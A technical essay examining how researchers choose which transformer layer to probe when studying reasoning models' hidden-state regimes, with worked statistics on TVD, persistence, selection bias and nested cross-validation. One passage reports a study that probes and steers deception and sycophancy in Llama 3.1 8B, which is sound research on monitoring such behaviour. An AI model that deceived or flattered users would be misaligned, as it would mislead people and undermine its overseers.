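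$$\text{TVD} = (\text{average chance of staying}) - \frac{1}{K}$$

When all switches out of a regime are also equally likely, and every regime has the same chance $p$ of staying, the spectral gap follows from the same two numbers:

$$\text{gap} = (1-p)\,\frac{K}{K-1}$$

The first formula closely matches the study's results for reasoning models. In one set of runs, Harrasse and colleagues fixed $K$ at 5 and reported the chance of staying and the TVD for three of these models on four datasets. Subtracting 0.2 from the chance of staying gives the reported TVD to two decimals in nine of the twelve cases, and comes within 0.03 in the others. For Qwen-1.5B on GSM8K, for example, the chance of staying is 0.83 and the TVD is 0.63. The formula fits the base models less well. Their TVD is up to 0.14 higher than it predicts, so some of their regimes must lead to a particular other regime unusually often.

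So for reasoning models the four curves carry roughly two curves' worth of information. A fall in TVD also has two possible causes that mean different things. Start with five regimes and a 0.80 chance of staying, which under these formulas gives a TVD of 0.60 and a gap of 0.25:

| Change | TVD | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three regimes instead of five | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Chance of staying falls to 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

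Losing regimes looks like the collapse the usual argument predicts. Switching more often among the same five regimes lowers TVD by the same amount and widens the gap even more, although it doesn't look like that collapse.

### Reading the curves

The layer-ablation curves plot each metric against depth for each model family. A bold line shows the average over datasets, faint lines show the individual datasets, and a dashed line marks the chosen layer. Despite the name, the models run with all their layers in place.

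Harrasse and colleagues divide the model's depth into three parts. In shallow layers, the metrics are noisy and similar for base and reasoning models, which they take as evidence that reasoning-specific representations have not formed yet. In the intermediate layers, TVD and the effective number of states are high, the spectral gap is low, and persistence is sustained. In very deep layers, TVD declines and the spectral gap widens, which they call consistent with output-mode collapse.

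The difference between base and reasoning models is visible in most layers, but they find it most stable in the middle band. The layers they chose are in this band: layer 22 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, 28 of 48 for Qwen2.5-14B and 20 of 28 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On average, these are about two thirds of the way up.

The argument is appealing because it needs no labels and uses the same sentence-end positions as the rest of the study. Asking for a stable band is also sensible, since a peak at a single layer could easily be chance. But the researchers give no rule for combining the metrics or for deciding where the band ends, so someone else reading the same curves could have picked a noticeably higher or lower layer.

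The interpretation that the deepest layers collapse toward the output is the weakest part. If late states bunched into a few prediction modes, the most direct sign in these curves would be a drop in the effective number of states. The description of those layers mentions only TVD and the spectral gap, which can both worsen just because states switch faster. Faster switching near the output would not be surprising, since the last layers prepare the next token, which can change abruptly from one sentence end to another. That would be a good reason to avoid the deepest layers when looking for slow patterns, but it would not mean that the states had collapsed into a few modes.

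### Could the method create the patterns itself?

Several steps of the method could produce long-lasting regimes even if the model had none, and Harrasse and colleagues tested the most likely ones. They report these controls for each model and dataset rather than as curves across depth, so the results help show whether the metrics are trustworthy but are only indirect evidence about which layer is best.

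The program adds a constant $\kappa = 1$ to the count of every transition when it estimates the transition table. The paper describes this as a prior that encourages persistence. Varying $\kappa$ from 0 to 5 changed the effective number of states by at most 0.10, TVD by at most 0.0093 and the spectral gap by at most 0.0092.

The prior can hardly explain the persistence in the results, because it adds the same constant $\kappa$ to every transition, which pulls the table towards random switching. In a system of five regimes, if 800 of a regime's 1,000 outgoing transitions are to itself, the estimated chance of staying falls from 0.800 to 801/1005, or 0.797, with $\kappa = 1$, and to 0.785 with $\kappa = 5$. A prior that favours persistence adds weight only to the transition from a regime to itself. *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization* (2009) introduced a version of this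 to stop models from switching unrealistically fast between speakers in a recording, and *Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (2026) uses the same method for emotions.

**The encoder's training pairs.** CEBRA learns to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors, which is a much more plausible source of artificial persistence. The researchers retrained it with positive pairs drawn at random from non-adjacent sentences of the same chain, then fitted the regimes to the sentences in their true order. Reasoning models still had a higher chance of staying and a higher TVD than base models in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, although for Qwen-14B on MATH the chances of staying were almost equal, at 0.66 and 0.65. (Given the overlap between the two metrics, this is closer to one finding than to two.)

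The levels changed much more than the ranking. For Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the base model's chance of staying fell from 0.74 to 0.50, while the reasoning model's fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. So the encoder creates some persistence, and the amount depends on the states it is given. That amount could also differ between layers, which would change the curves' shape, but the published control doesn't test this.

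Random pairs still allow another shortcut. Both sentences in a positive pair come from the same problem, so the encoder can learn to recognise the problem. A regime that meant "this chain is about geometry" would last from the first sentence to the last. An analysis with PCA, which uses no pairs, also found the difference between base and reasoning models. This is some reassurance, but the PCA analysis tended to split the chains into many short-lived regimes.

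**The order of the sentences.** For the remaining control, the researchers kept the encoder's vectors, shuffled the sentences within each chain and fitted the regimes again. If the regimes reflected only the topic of a problem, shuffling would make no difference. On GSM8K, the average run had these lengths in sentences:

| Model | Base, true order | Base, shuffled | Reasoning, true order | Reasoning, shuffled |
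|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.16 | 1.32 | 6.12 | 2.14 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.20 | 1.96 | 7.98 | 3.04 |
| Llama-8B | 6.48 | 4.55 | 7.82 | 3.05 |

Shuffling the sentences shortened runs in every case, and the gap between reasoning and base models was larger in the true order in all 12 combinations. Most of the extra persistence of reasoning models therefore depends on the order of their sentences. Some models still have runs of three to five sentences after shuffling, probably because one regime dominates a whole chain, as in 1111111112.

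Shuffling also made the predictions much worse. In the true order, on GSM8K and MATH, the regimes explained between 0.035 and 0.116 more of the variance in the next vector than a single linear rule did. After shuffling, they explained 0.05 to 0.44 less than the single rule in every case. That drop is large, but the gains in the true order are modest, and in all six comparisons the gain was smaller for the reasoning model than for its base model. Longer-lasting regimes evidently aren't necessarily more useful for predicting the next step.

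Higher accuracy alone does not seem to explain why reasoning models look more persistent. On the 1,116 GSM8K problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved, with five regimes each, the average run was 2.86 sentences in the base model and 8.65 in the reasoning model.

These controls can't separate reasoning from anything else that unfolds in order. A chain of thought usually begins by restating the problem and ends by stating an answer, and a hidden state that only tracked position in the text would also give long runs that shuffling destroys. In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar found something like this in the same Llama-based reasoning model. They fitted switching linear systems to 997 chains on MATH problems, at layer 16 of 32, and compared the inferred regimes with labelled phases of reasoning. The normalised mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated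 groupings and 1 for identical ones, never exceeded 0.005. The regimes followed position in the text and type of token instead.

This doesn't refute the choice of layer 22. Layer 16 is lower, and Gupta and Kumar attribute the failure partly to PCA, whose main directions were unrelated to the phases. A contrastive encoder might have kept information that PCA discarded. Using stage labels from another language model, Harrasse and colleagues did find that some of their regimes line up with stages such as checking an earlier result. But none of the four metrics measures what a regime means, and a layer whose regimes tracked only position could produce curves that look just as good.

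## Do those curves justify choosing a middle layer?

The curves only weakly justify choosing a middle layer. They suggest that a layer about two thirds of the way up is a reasonable place to look for regimes, but Harrasse and colleagues also find clear regimes in the final layers, and several of their main results come from those layers.

Their detailed comparison of base and reasoning models on each dataset uses layers 31, 47 and 27, which they call final. The main comparison, averaged over the four datasets, gives the Llama reasoning model 4.65 effective states. This matches the final-layer results, whereas averaging over middle and final layers would give 4.55.

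In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 and fitted regimes at layer 31 at several points during training. In the first quarter of training, the effective number of regimes rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH. Nine regimes would be surprising if the layer had collapsed into a few prediction modes. Carson and Reisizadeh also studied the final layer, using other models and another method, and settled on four regimes.

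In one experiment using the chosen middle layers, Harrasse and colleagues fitted regimes to one model of a pair and used them to predict the other model's path. The base model's regimes predicted the reasoning model's path 25% less well than the reasoning model's own regimes did, and the loss in the opposite direction was 17%. But even the reasoning models' own regimes explained only 24% to 48% of the variance in the next vector, compared with 45% to 65% in the base models. The weakest fits were in Llama at layer 22.

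### Comparing the middle and final layers

Harrasse and colleagues publish one table for the final layers and another that averages over the middle and final layers. They don't list the middle layers separately, but if both layers count equally in the average, then

$$\text{middle} = 2 \times \text{average} - \text{final}$$

For the Qwen-14B reasoning model on GSM8K, TVD is 0.62 at the final layer and 0.64 on average, so it should be 0.66 at the middle layer. The next table applies this formula to the reasoning models and averages the results over the four datasets. Harrasse and colleagues don't report the middle-layer figures, which are estimates calculated from the other two values.

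| Metric | Llama-8B, middle → final | Qwen-14B, middle → final | Qwen-1.5B, middle → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | 0.598 → 0.598 | 0.620 → 0.585 | 0.638 → 0.608 |
| Effective states | 4.45 → 4.65 | 5.55 → 5.80 | 5.55 → 5.30 |
| Chance of staying | 0.828 → 0.818 | 0.813 → 0.768 | 0.820 → 0.795 |
| Spectral gap | 0.088 → 0.098 | 0.095 → 0.115 | 0.070 → 0.065 |

Rounding in the published tables could shift any change in TVD by up to 0.02, so the two drops of about 0.03 are probably real. They are small compared with the difference between reasoning and base models, which is at least 0.12 at these layers. If late states bunch into a few modes, the effective number of states should fall. It rises slightly in two of the three models, but all three changes are smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs.

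These numbers show no marked collapse at the final layers. The hidden states could still collapse there without the numbers showing it, because the encoder can enlarge faint differences before the regimes are fitted. The curves depend on the same encoder, so they can't establish that the hidden states do collapse.

The clearest bunching is at a middle layer. For the base Qwen-1.5B on MMLU-Pro, the same calculation gives 1.2 effective states at layer 20, a 0.99 chance of staying in the same state and a TVD of 0.09. We would expect these values if BIC selected a single regime in four of the five runs. The same model has two effective states at the final layer.

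### Three good curves for the price of two

Persistence and the number of regimes together set a lower bound on TVD, so high TVD, many effective states and sustained persistence are not three independent reasons to choose a layer.

Since the TVD of a row is the sum of its excesses over $1/K$, a row whose chance $p$ of staying is above $1/K$ must satisfy

$$\text{TVD of the row} \;\ge\; p - \frac{1}{K}$$

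With four regimes, the row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a TVD of 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, which equals this floor. The row (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) has a TVD of 0.50 because one switch is also more common than chance.

The published averages lie almost on this floor, even though BIC chose a different number of regimes for different models. For the Llama reasoning model, the chance of staying is 0.82 and the effective number of states is 4.65. The formula gives 0.82 − 1/4.65 = 0.60, which is the reported TVD. Across all eight models, four base and four reasoning, the formula comes within about 0.01 of the reported average. (It can come out slightly too high because it uses averages over datasets and effective states in place of $K$.)

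Harrasse and colleagues call the higher TVD of reasoning models their most consistent evidence of more differentiated transitions. In the Qwen-14B pair, TVD rises from 0.43 to 0.59, but the chance of staying in the same state barely changes (0.78 to 0.77). The rise comes from an increase in the effective number of states, from 3.0 to 5.8. The reasoning model has more effective states, but it doesn't necessarily switch among them in a more distinctive pattern.

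The small drops in TVD between the middle and final layers come mainly from faster switching instead. In Qwen-14B, faster switching accounts for the entire drop, because the chance of staying falls by 0.045 while the number of states goes up slightly. In Qwen-1.5B, it accounts for most of the drop.

### Persistence depends on the number of regimes

Harrasse and colleagues prove that if a model has more regimes than the process that generated the data, the data don't determine persistence. This makes their own persistence curves harder to interpret.

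Suppose the true process has two regimes, spends half its time in each, and stays put with probability 0.9 at every step. Persistence is then 0.9. Now replace the second regime with two identical copies that follow the same rule, and let the process pick one of them at random whenever it is in that regime. Every possible path has the same probability as before, but a hop from one copy to the other now counts as a switch. In general, persistence falls by

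$$\pi_r\,T_{rr}\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\pi_r$ is the share of time spent in the split regime, $T_{rr}$ is the chance of staying in it, and $\delta$ is the chance that a step that stays in it also stays in the same copy. Here that is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, so persistence drops from 0.9 to 0.675 without any change in the data.

BIC should reject an exact copy of a state, because the copy adds parameters without improving the fit. The practical danger is a near-copy that does improve the fit. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* gives an example with a simulated animal that has two kinds of movement and a 0.9 chance of continuing with each. In one kind, very long steps are more common than the fitted model's standard bell-like curve allows. Splitting that kind into two states lets the model combine two curves, and BIC selected three states in all 100 runs. The fitted model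 would then switch between two states while the animal continued with the same kind of movement.

The choice of $K$ changes which language model looks more persistent. In the final-layer table, where BIC chose $K$, the reasoning model has a lower chance of staying in the same regime than its base model in four of the twelve comparisons with Llama-8B, Qwen-14B and Qwen-1.5B. In all four, it also uses at least three more effective states. When Harrasse and colleagues fixed $K$ at 5 for every model, the reasoning model had the higher chance of staying in all twelve comparisons. For Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the chance of staying is 0.81 for the base model and 0.75 for the reasoning model with BIC's choice of $K$, but 0.74 and 0.82 with five regimes.

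The same thing can happen between layers. If linear rules describe layer 30 less well than layer 22, BIC may add a regime at layer 30, and persistence may fall there even though the transformer stays in each kind of step just as long. Using the same $K$ for all layers removes this difference, but that $K$ can still be too high for some of them. Plotting persistence for several values of $K$ would show whether the shape of the curve depends on $K$.

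A second criterion for choosing $K$ would also help. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* tested the integrated completed likelihood, which favours states that are easy to tell apart. This criterion chose the correct number of states, two, in at least 92% of runs in five of the seven misspecified scenarios, but it can choose too few when genuine states overlap.

Even with the right $K$, measured persistence depends partly on how often the program assigns a sentence to the wrong regime. Harrasse and colleagues prove that if a share $\varepsilon$ of assignments are wrong, measured persistence can fall below the true value by at most $2\varepsilon$. With 5% errors, a true persistence of 0.9 could be measured as low as 0.8. A dip in the curve at a layer may therefore mean only that regimes are harder to distinguish there.

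### Swapping the regimes' rules

Harrasse and colleagues use the state-swap test to check whether it matters which regime's rule applies to which sentence. They keep the fitted rules but randomly exchange the regime labels, so the rule for regime 3 might be used to make predictions for sentences in regime 1. They then measure how much less of the next vector's variance the rules explain.

Swapping hurts the predictions at every layer tested, and more so in later layers. The researchers take this to mean that the structure consolidates as the hidden state approaches the output. But they exclude late layers, arguing that the states there collapse into a few output modes. If the regimes become better defined with depth, that is a reason to study late layers.

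The two interpretations are compatible only if the first is weakened. The size of the drop depends on how far apart the rules' predictions are. Using the wrong rule moves the prediction by 0.2 if the two rules predict 0.4 and 0.6, but by 1 if they predict 0 and 1. Late states would therefore also produce a large drop if they formed tight, widely separated groups according to the next token. The test shows that the late regimes are distinct, but not whether they are different kinds of reasoning or different kinds of output.

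### Nudging a base model at its final layer

Harrasse and colleagues also tried to transfer a reasoning model's regimes into its base model, a method they call policy transplantation. Every 20 tokens, their program reads the base model's hidden state, finds the nearest regime of the reasoning model and looks up the regime most likely to come next. It then pushes the hidden state toward that next regime, at layer 27 in Qwen-1.5B and layer 31 in Llama-8B.

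The test used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the nudges, at least one of eight new attempts succeeded on 60% of these problems for Qwen-1.5B and 46% for Llama-8B, both on GSM8K. On the other reported datasets, the figure was between 22% and 33%.

Some of these successes would probably have happened without the nudges. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, and then a 34% chance of at least one success in the next eight. The researchers set the comparison score to zero because of how they had picked the problems, and didn't give the unmodified model eight new attempts. They also don't report a test with random nudges of the same size.

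The choice of layer makes the result even harder to interpret. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector to add to a model's hidden states at one layer, using correct solutions to mathematics problems as the reward. At layer 27, the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt instead raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. At layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector had a similar but weaker effect, raising the probability of "Step".

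If the layers Harrasse and colleagues chose are the last ones, their nudges can act only by changing the next token, and may work by occasionally inserting a useful word such as "Wait". If they are the second-to-last, the effect may be only a little less direct. Sinii and colleagues found that a vector at the second-to-last layer of the Qwen model worked mostly through the final feed-forward part and the output, and left the attention pattern almost unchanged.

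The experiment is therefore evidence that final-layer regimes contain information that can help the model, but only weak evidence that they capture how the model reasons. Repeating it at layers 20 and 22 with the same problems would be a better guide to which layer to choose than any of the curves.

### Choosing a layer by looking at the result

Choosing a layer from these curves also risks circular analysis, or double dipping, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines as using the same data first to select what to analyse and then to test it. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes a close parallel in neuroscience, where an early paper chose its time windows after inspecting the plotted difference between two conditions. Here, the layer corresponds to the time window, and the base and reasoning models correspond to the two conditions.

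Harrasse and colleagues justify their choice of middle layers partly by saying that the difference between base and reasoning models is most stable there. That difference is also their main finding, and the curves come from the same models and datasets as that finding.

Suppose the true difference in TVD were 0.12 at each of 30 layers, and each measurement had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest measured difference would then average about 0.18. If the true difference were zero at every layer, the largest measured difference would still average about 0.06. The actual overestimate should be smaller, because neighbouring layers share much of their error and the researchers looked for a stable band rather than a single peak.

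They can reasonably reply that the difference is visible across most of the depth, so a researcher would have found it at almost any layer. Their final-layer results are especially useful because nobody chose those layers for the size of the difference. The reasoning model has the higher TVD in all twelve comparisons.

The back-calculated figures support this reply. In Llama-8B, the average difference in TVD is 0.12 at both the middle and final layers. In Qwen-14B, it is 0.13 at the middle layer and 0.15 at the final one. In Qwen-1.5B, it is 0.31 at the middle layer and 0.22 at the final one. Excluding the MMLU-Pro case where the base model has almost a single regime, the Qwen-1.5B average is 0.21 at both layers.

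The main finding hardly depends on the layer, so it isn't evidence that the middle layer is better. By this measure, the contrast between base and reasoning models also isn't clearly more consistent at the middle layer, because the two Qwen-14B models are practically tied there on both MATH and MMLU-Pro.

### What would make the curves a real justification?

The researchers would need to decide how to choose a layer before seeing the curves. They could pick the layer where switching regimes improve predictions on held-out chains most over a single linear rule, and take the lower layer if two are close. They could choose a layer this way using GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro, then test it on MATH. MATH would be a demanding test because its regimes resemble those of the other three datasets least.

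Each layer would also need its own controls, because a probe can beat chance even when the model's weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights and tested many combinations of layer and direction for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual significance threshold, as some will by chance in so many tests. Correcting for the number of tests would remove them, but a simple probe also beat chance, probably because even random layers preserve some information about which words a sentence contains.

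The paper recommends comparing a trained network with a copy whose weights have been randomised. For the layer curves, we would feed the same chains of thought to an untrained Llama and fit regimes at every layer. If the untrained model also had a plateau in the middle, the plateau would have to come from the text or the method. The base models are already a weaker control of this kind, since they show what was there before training on chains of thought.

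Shuffling the sentences at every layer would also help, but even a path that drifts at random could pass this test, because it can have long runs that shuffling destroys. *Surrogate time series* describes a stricter approach, which is to look for the least interesting explanation consistent with the data. The researcher generates artificial paths that keep the real path's gradual drift but are otherwise random, and checks whether the real path scores higher.

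*Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (2015) warns that these artificial paths behave the same way from start to finish, while real data may not. A chain of thought moves from restating a problem to answering it, so it could differ from the artificial paths for that reason alone.

Finally, justifying a middle layer requires a criterion from outside the regime model. Harrasse and colleagues could use their stage labels. On GSM8K, a single regime in Qwen-1.5B contained 78% of the sentences about managing uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. They could repeat this comparison at every layer and plot how well the regimes match the labels. If the match peaked near layer 20 and fell by layer 27, they would have a good reason to prefer the middle layer, but if it stayed level, either layer would do.

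## How should a layer be chosen in practice?

A researcher who has labels, such as which steps are correct, can probe every layer and keep the one that scores best. Without labels, the researcher can fix a relative depth in advance or choose a layer by the geometry of its states. A researcher can also read many layers at once, which makes the choice matter less but makes it harder to say where in the model the information is.

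### Sweeping the layers with labels

One run of the model produces the states of every layer. The researcher records them all at the chosen token, trains one probe per layer and compares their scores on held-out examples. Training the probes takes little compute, and labelling the examples is usually more work. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) probed every second layer of Qwen3-8B, and training took one to two hours on a single GPU for each version of the model.

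As with the curves of Harrasse and colleagues, the danger is in choosing a layer and judging it on the same data. Suppose three layers are equally good, so that a probe at any of them would be right 75% of the time on unlimited data. The researcher splits the examples into three parts, trains on two and tests on the third, and does this for each part in turn (three-fold cross-validation). With some luck involved, the accuracies might be:

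| Layer | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 78% | 75% | 76% |
| 16 | 81% | 75% | 75% | 77% |
| 22 | 70% | 72% | 74% | 72% |

Layer 16 has the highest score, 77%, which is two points above any layer's true accuracy. Its lucky 81% on part 1 both helped it get selected and raised its reported score.

Nested cross-validation prevents this. The researcher puts part 1 aside, chooses a layer using only parts 2 and 3, and then looks up that layer's score on part 1. Layer 10 leads on parts 2 and 3 with 76.5%, and it scores 75% on part 1. With part 2 or part 3 set aside, layer 16 leads with 78% and scores 75% on the part that had no influence on the choice. The average of the three scores is 75%, the true value. (The example skips one step. The probes that decide the choice shouldn't have trained on the set-aside part either, so the full procedure splits the remaining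 data again and trains fresh probes for the selection.)

Different rounds can select different layers, as they do here, so the 75% describes the whole procedure of sweeping and selecting rather than any one layer. To get a single layer for later analysis, the researcher can run the selection again on all the data and report the nested score alongside that layer.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured the bias in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They probed 12 layers of each model for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task. Depending on the task, the best layer's score was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the score of the layer chosen on held-out data, and the bias did not grow with the number of layers in the model.

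If all twelve layers were equally good, with accuracy around 70% and independent errors, the bias would have been about 0.026. The measured bias of 0.019 is smaller, probably because neighbouring layers share errors and some layers really are better than others. With 100 test examples instead of 800, chance errors would be almost three times as large, so the bias could rise to about 0.05.

A bias of that size matters when the effect is small. Mendi and Bent studied a model that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak up. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664, while a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 0.631. The word classifier has no layers to choose from, so choosing the probe's best layer on the test set could produce a gap of 0.033 by chance. One of their analyses had only 196 examples.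 Mendi and Bent avoided this bias by choosing layers using only the training data, and they treat the remaining gap as little evidence of an early decision. At the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976, which is too high for this bias to explain.

### The best layer for which data, and for what purpose?

The best layer found by a sweep can depend on the examples used. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) includes, as a baseline, a linear probe on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained to recognise the correct answer among several candidates. When the researchers swept all 32 layers on each of six question sets about science, common sense and everyday situations, the best layer was always between 13 and 16. When they selected the layer on a single set of factual questions instead, it was between 9 and 13.

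This is weak evidence that the best layer for facts is earlier. The probes were trained on the reasoning questions and got only 28% to 46% of the factual questions right, when guessing would get about 25%. With scores that low, small chance differences can decide which layer scores best, so choosing a layer on a task where every layer does badly is not much better than picking one at random. Probes trained on the factual sets did best at layer 12 or 16, but that sweep covered only six layers.

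A layer chosen on one task may also work poorly on another. The probe for HellaSwag, a set of questions about how a described event continues, got 86% of those questions right but averaged 46% on seven other question sets. A researcher who wants a probe that works across tasks should therefore include a second task in the data used to choose the layer.

The choice of layer also depends on the purpose of the probe. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose separate layers for detecting and for steering three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: deception, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim) and awareness that a situation is high-stakes.

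For detection, they scored a simple probe at every layer by cross-validation on the training data and took the earliest layer with the top score. For steering, they gave the model transcripts that didn't show the behaviour, added each layer's direction to the states, and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. Let $D$ be the average probability of "yes" minus that of "no". Their measure is the normalised indirect effect:

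$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{without}}}{D_{\text{with}} - D_{\text{without}}}$$

The effect of steering is scored as 0 if steering does nothing and 1 if the model answers as it does for transcripts that really show the behaviour. The five neighbouring layers with the largest total effect were chosen.

| Behaviour | Detection layer | Steering layers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
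| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

For high stakes and sycophancy, the best steering layers end nine or ten layers before the best detection layer. Similarly, the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found steered best from around layer 10 but made a poor probe. A layer chosen for detection is therefore a doubtful choice for steering, and vice versa.

The layer chosen for deception depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so a rule that accepted any score within 0.004 of the best and preferred later layers would have picked layer 20. The choice of steering layers also depends on the measure. In most tests, steering shifted the model's yes-or-no answers but hardly changed the behaviour in its written text, as rated by another model, so a sweep based on that text might have picked different layers.

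### Fixing a relative depth in advance

The simplest method is to pick a fixed fraction of the model's depth, such as 0.6, and probe the nearest layer in every model. This requires no labels or extra compute, and because the layer is chosen before the results are seen, the choice can't inflate them. A fixed depth is easiest to defend when earlier work has found a broad band of good layers for a similar property, or when a study compares many models and a separate sweep for each would add noise to the comparison.

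*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* gives an idea of the price. Its main method is a detector that reads, among other things, the states at six layers. The researchers fixed the six in advance at the same relative depths in three models, from a quarter to seven eighths of the way up. They based the choice on the usual argument against early and late layers. Afterwards they retrained the detector on Llama 3.1 8B with other sets of layers:

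| Layers read | Accuracy on reasoning | Accuracy on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Six from 0–10 | 63.7% | 52.5% |
| Six from 11–21 | 75.6% | 61.3% |
| Six from 22–31 | 69.5% | 57.3% |
| Six from 8–28, fixed in advance | 72.6% | 60.3% |
| All 32 | 74.0% | 63.7% |

On reasoning, the fixed layers were 3 points worse than six layers from the middle third. The researchers still used the fixed layers, so the sweep did not inflate their main results. Choosing a layer that is too late also seems to do less harm than choosing one that is too early, since the late third beat the early third by about 6 points. However, the task was to judge a finished answer, and the best layers for steps in a model's own chain of thought could be different.

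The main risk is that a good depth in one model may be poor in another. Bajwa and Poesio used layer 20 of 32 to detect high stakes, a relative depth of 0.63. They note that McKenzie and colleagues had earlier chosen layer 31 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter model, a relative depth of 0.39, using data from the same training set. The two teams used different probes and scores, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a researcher who applied 0.63 to the larger model would have read layer 50 instead of layer 31. That would do no harm if the larger model's scores are flat between those layers, but the researcher would have to sweep the layers to find out.

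### Choosing a layer by its geometry

Batra and colleagues, whose survey found no depth that suited every model and task, propose a formula that scores layers without any labels. They call it the Stable Geometry Index (SGI). The researcher runs unlabeled texts through the model, collects one vector per text at each layer, and computes a score for the layer from the resulting matrix:

$$G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell$$

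The chosen layer is the one with the highest $G$, or the later layer if there is a tie. Most of the terms in the formula use quantities rescaled across the layers of one model, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

The capacity term $C$ rewards layers whose states spread over many directions. If $Z$ is the rescaled logarithm of the effective rank,

$$C = Z(1+Z)$$

A layer halfway up the scale gets 0.75 and the top layer gets 2, so the formula strongly favours layers near the maximum.

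The residual term $R$ depends on how the singular values fall off. If they follow a power law, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, then a plot of their logarithms against the logarithm of their rank is a straight line. Let $x$ be the share of the variation that the best straight line explains. It is 1 for that sequence but only 0.43 for 1, 1, 1, 0.1, which stays level and then drops. With $\tilde{x}$ as the rescaled value,

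$$R = (1-\tilde{x})^2$$

A layer scores higher the less it resembles a power law. Batra and colleagues interpret deviations from the power law as structure in the states, but the main support for including this term is that it improves the results.

The stability term $S$ is the sum of three parts, each worth up to about 1. Two of them use the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest. When it is very large, some directions have almost no spread, and a probe that relies on them may be sensitive to noise. One part uses the rescaled condition number and the other ranks layers by it, so both give higher scores to layers with lower condition numbers.

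The third part of $S$ estimates how many dimensions the states vary in locally, using the distances from each state to its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly along a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, while in ten dimensions it is typically only 7% farther. Layers with more local dimensions score higher.

The depth term $P$ uses no data at all. With $d$ as the relative depth, it is the rescaled value of

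$$d^4(1-d)$$

which peaks at $d = 0.8$. A layer at that depth gets 1, a layer halfway up gets about 0.38, and the last layer gets 0. The other terms can contribute about 6 points in total, so they can outweigh this preference.

Batra and colleagues tested the index on 383 combinations of encoder model, dataset, type of probe and way of combining tokens:

| Method | Gain over the last layer | Chosen layer in the top three |
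|---|---|---|
| SGI | 1.20 points | 51.7% |
| Effective rank alone | 0.45 points | 42.8% |
| Always the last layer | 0 | 38.9% |
| Best layer, found with labels | 3.00 points | 100% |

The index achieves 40% of the gain from a perfect choice of layer and outperforms every single geometric measure in the comparison. The gain disappears without the capacity term. Without the depth term, it falls to 0.73 points, so a substantial part of the benefit comes from that term's built-in preference for late-middle layers.

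These figures may be slightly too high. The researchers compared versions of the formula on the same 383 combinations that produced the main reported gain, and the published version did best. If they also used those results to design the formula, the gain includes some of the selection bias that affects a labeled sweep.

The larger problem for a study of reasoning is that the figures are for encoders. On four small decoder-only models, tested on multiple-choice questions, choosing a layer with the index gained 0.11 points over the last layer, while a perfect choice would have gained 1.60. On a larger decoder-only model, Qwen3.5-4B, the index gained 0.89 points but was still 2.90 points below the best layer, and that result rests on only six comparisons. Batra and colleagues did not test the index on steps of reasoning.

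Any formula of this kind is also limited because the spread of the states may be unrelated to reasoning. In the earlier example, where the states lie almost along one line, a probe could still read three properties from the directions in which the states barely vary. Such a layer would probably rank low on the index because its effective rank is low and its condition number is 97.

### Probing all layers together

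A researcher who doesn't need to pick out a single layer can train the probe on all of them. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's hidden states show that it needs a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, to solve a task. They had the model answer without tools and labeled a task as needing one if the model failed. They joined the states from every layer at the prompt's last token into one vector and trained a linear probe on 900 tasks.

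On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across six models and was 0.957 for Qwen3-14B. The property is fairly close to reasoning because it concerns whether the model can work out the answer unaided. But a high score from all layers together doesn't show that a single layer would have done worse, so it is worth probing single layers on the same data for comparison.

The probe trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, but it is large enough to overfit. For Llama 3.1 8B, the joined vector has about 131,000 numbers, far more than there are training examples, so some set of weights would almost certainly fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. Sun and colleagues penalized large weights to limit this. One layer already has more than 4,000 numbers, so a single-layer probe can overfit too, but joining the layers makes the problem worse.

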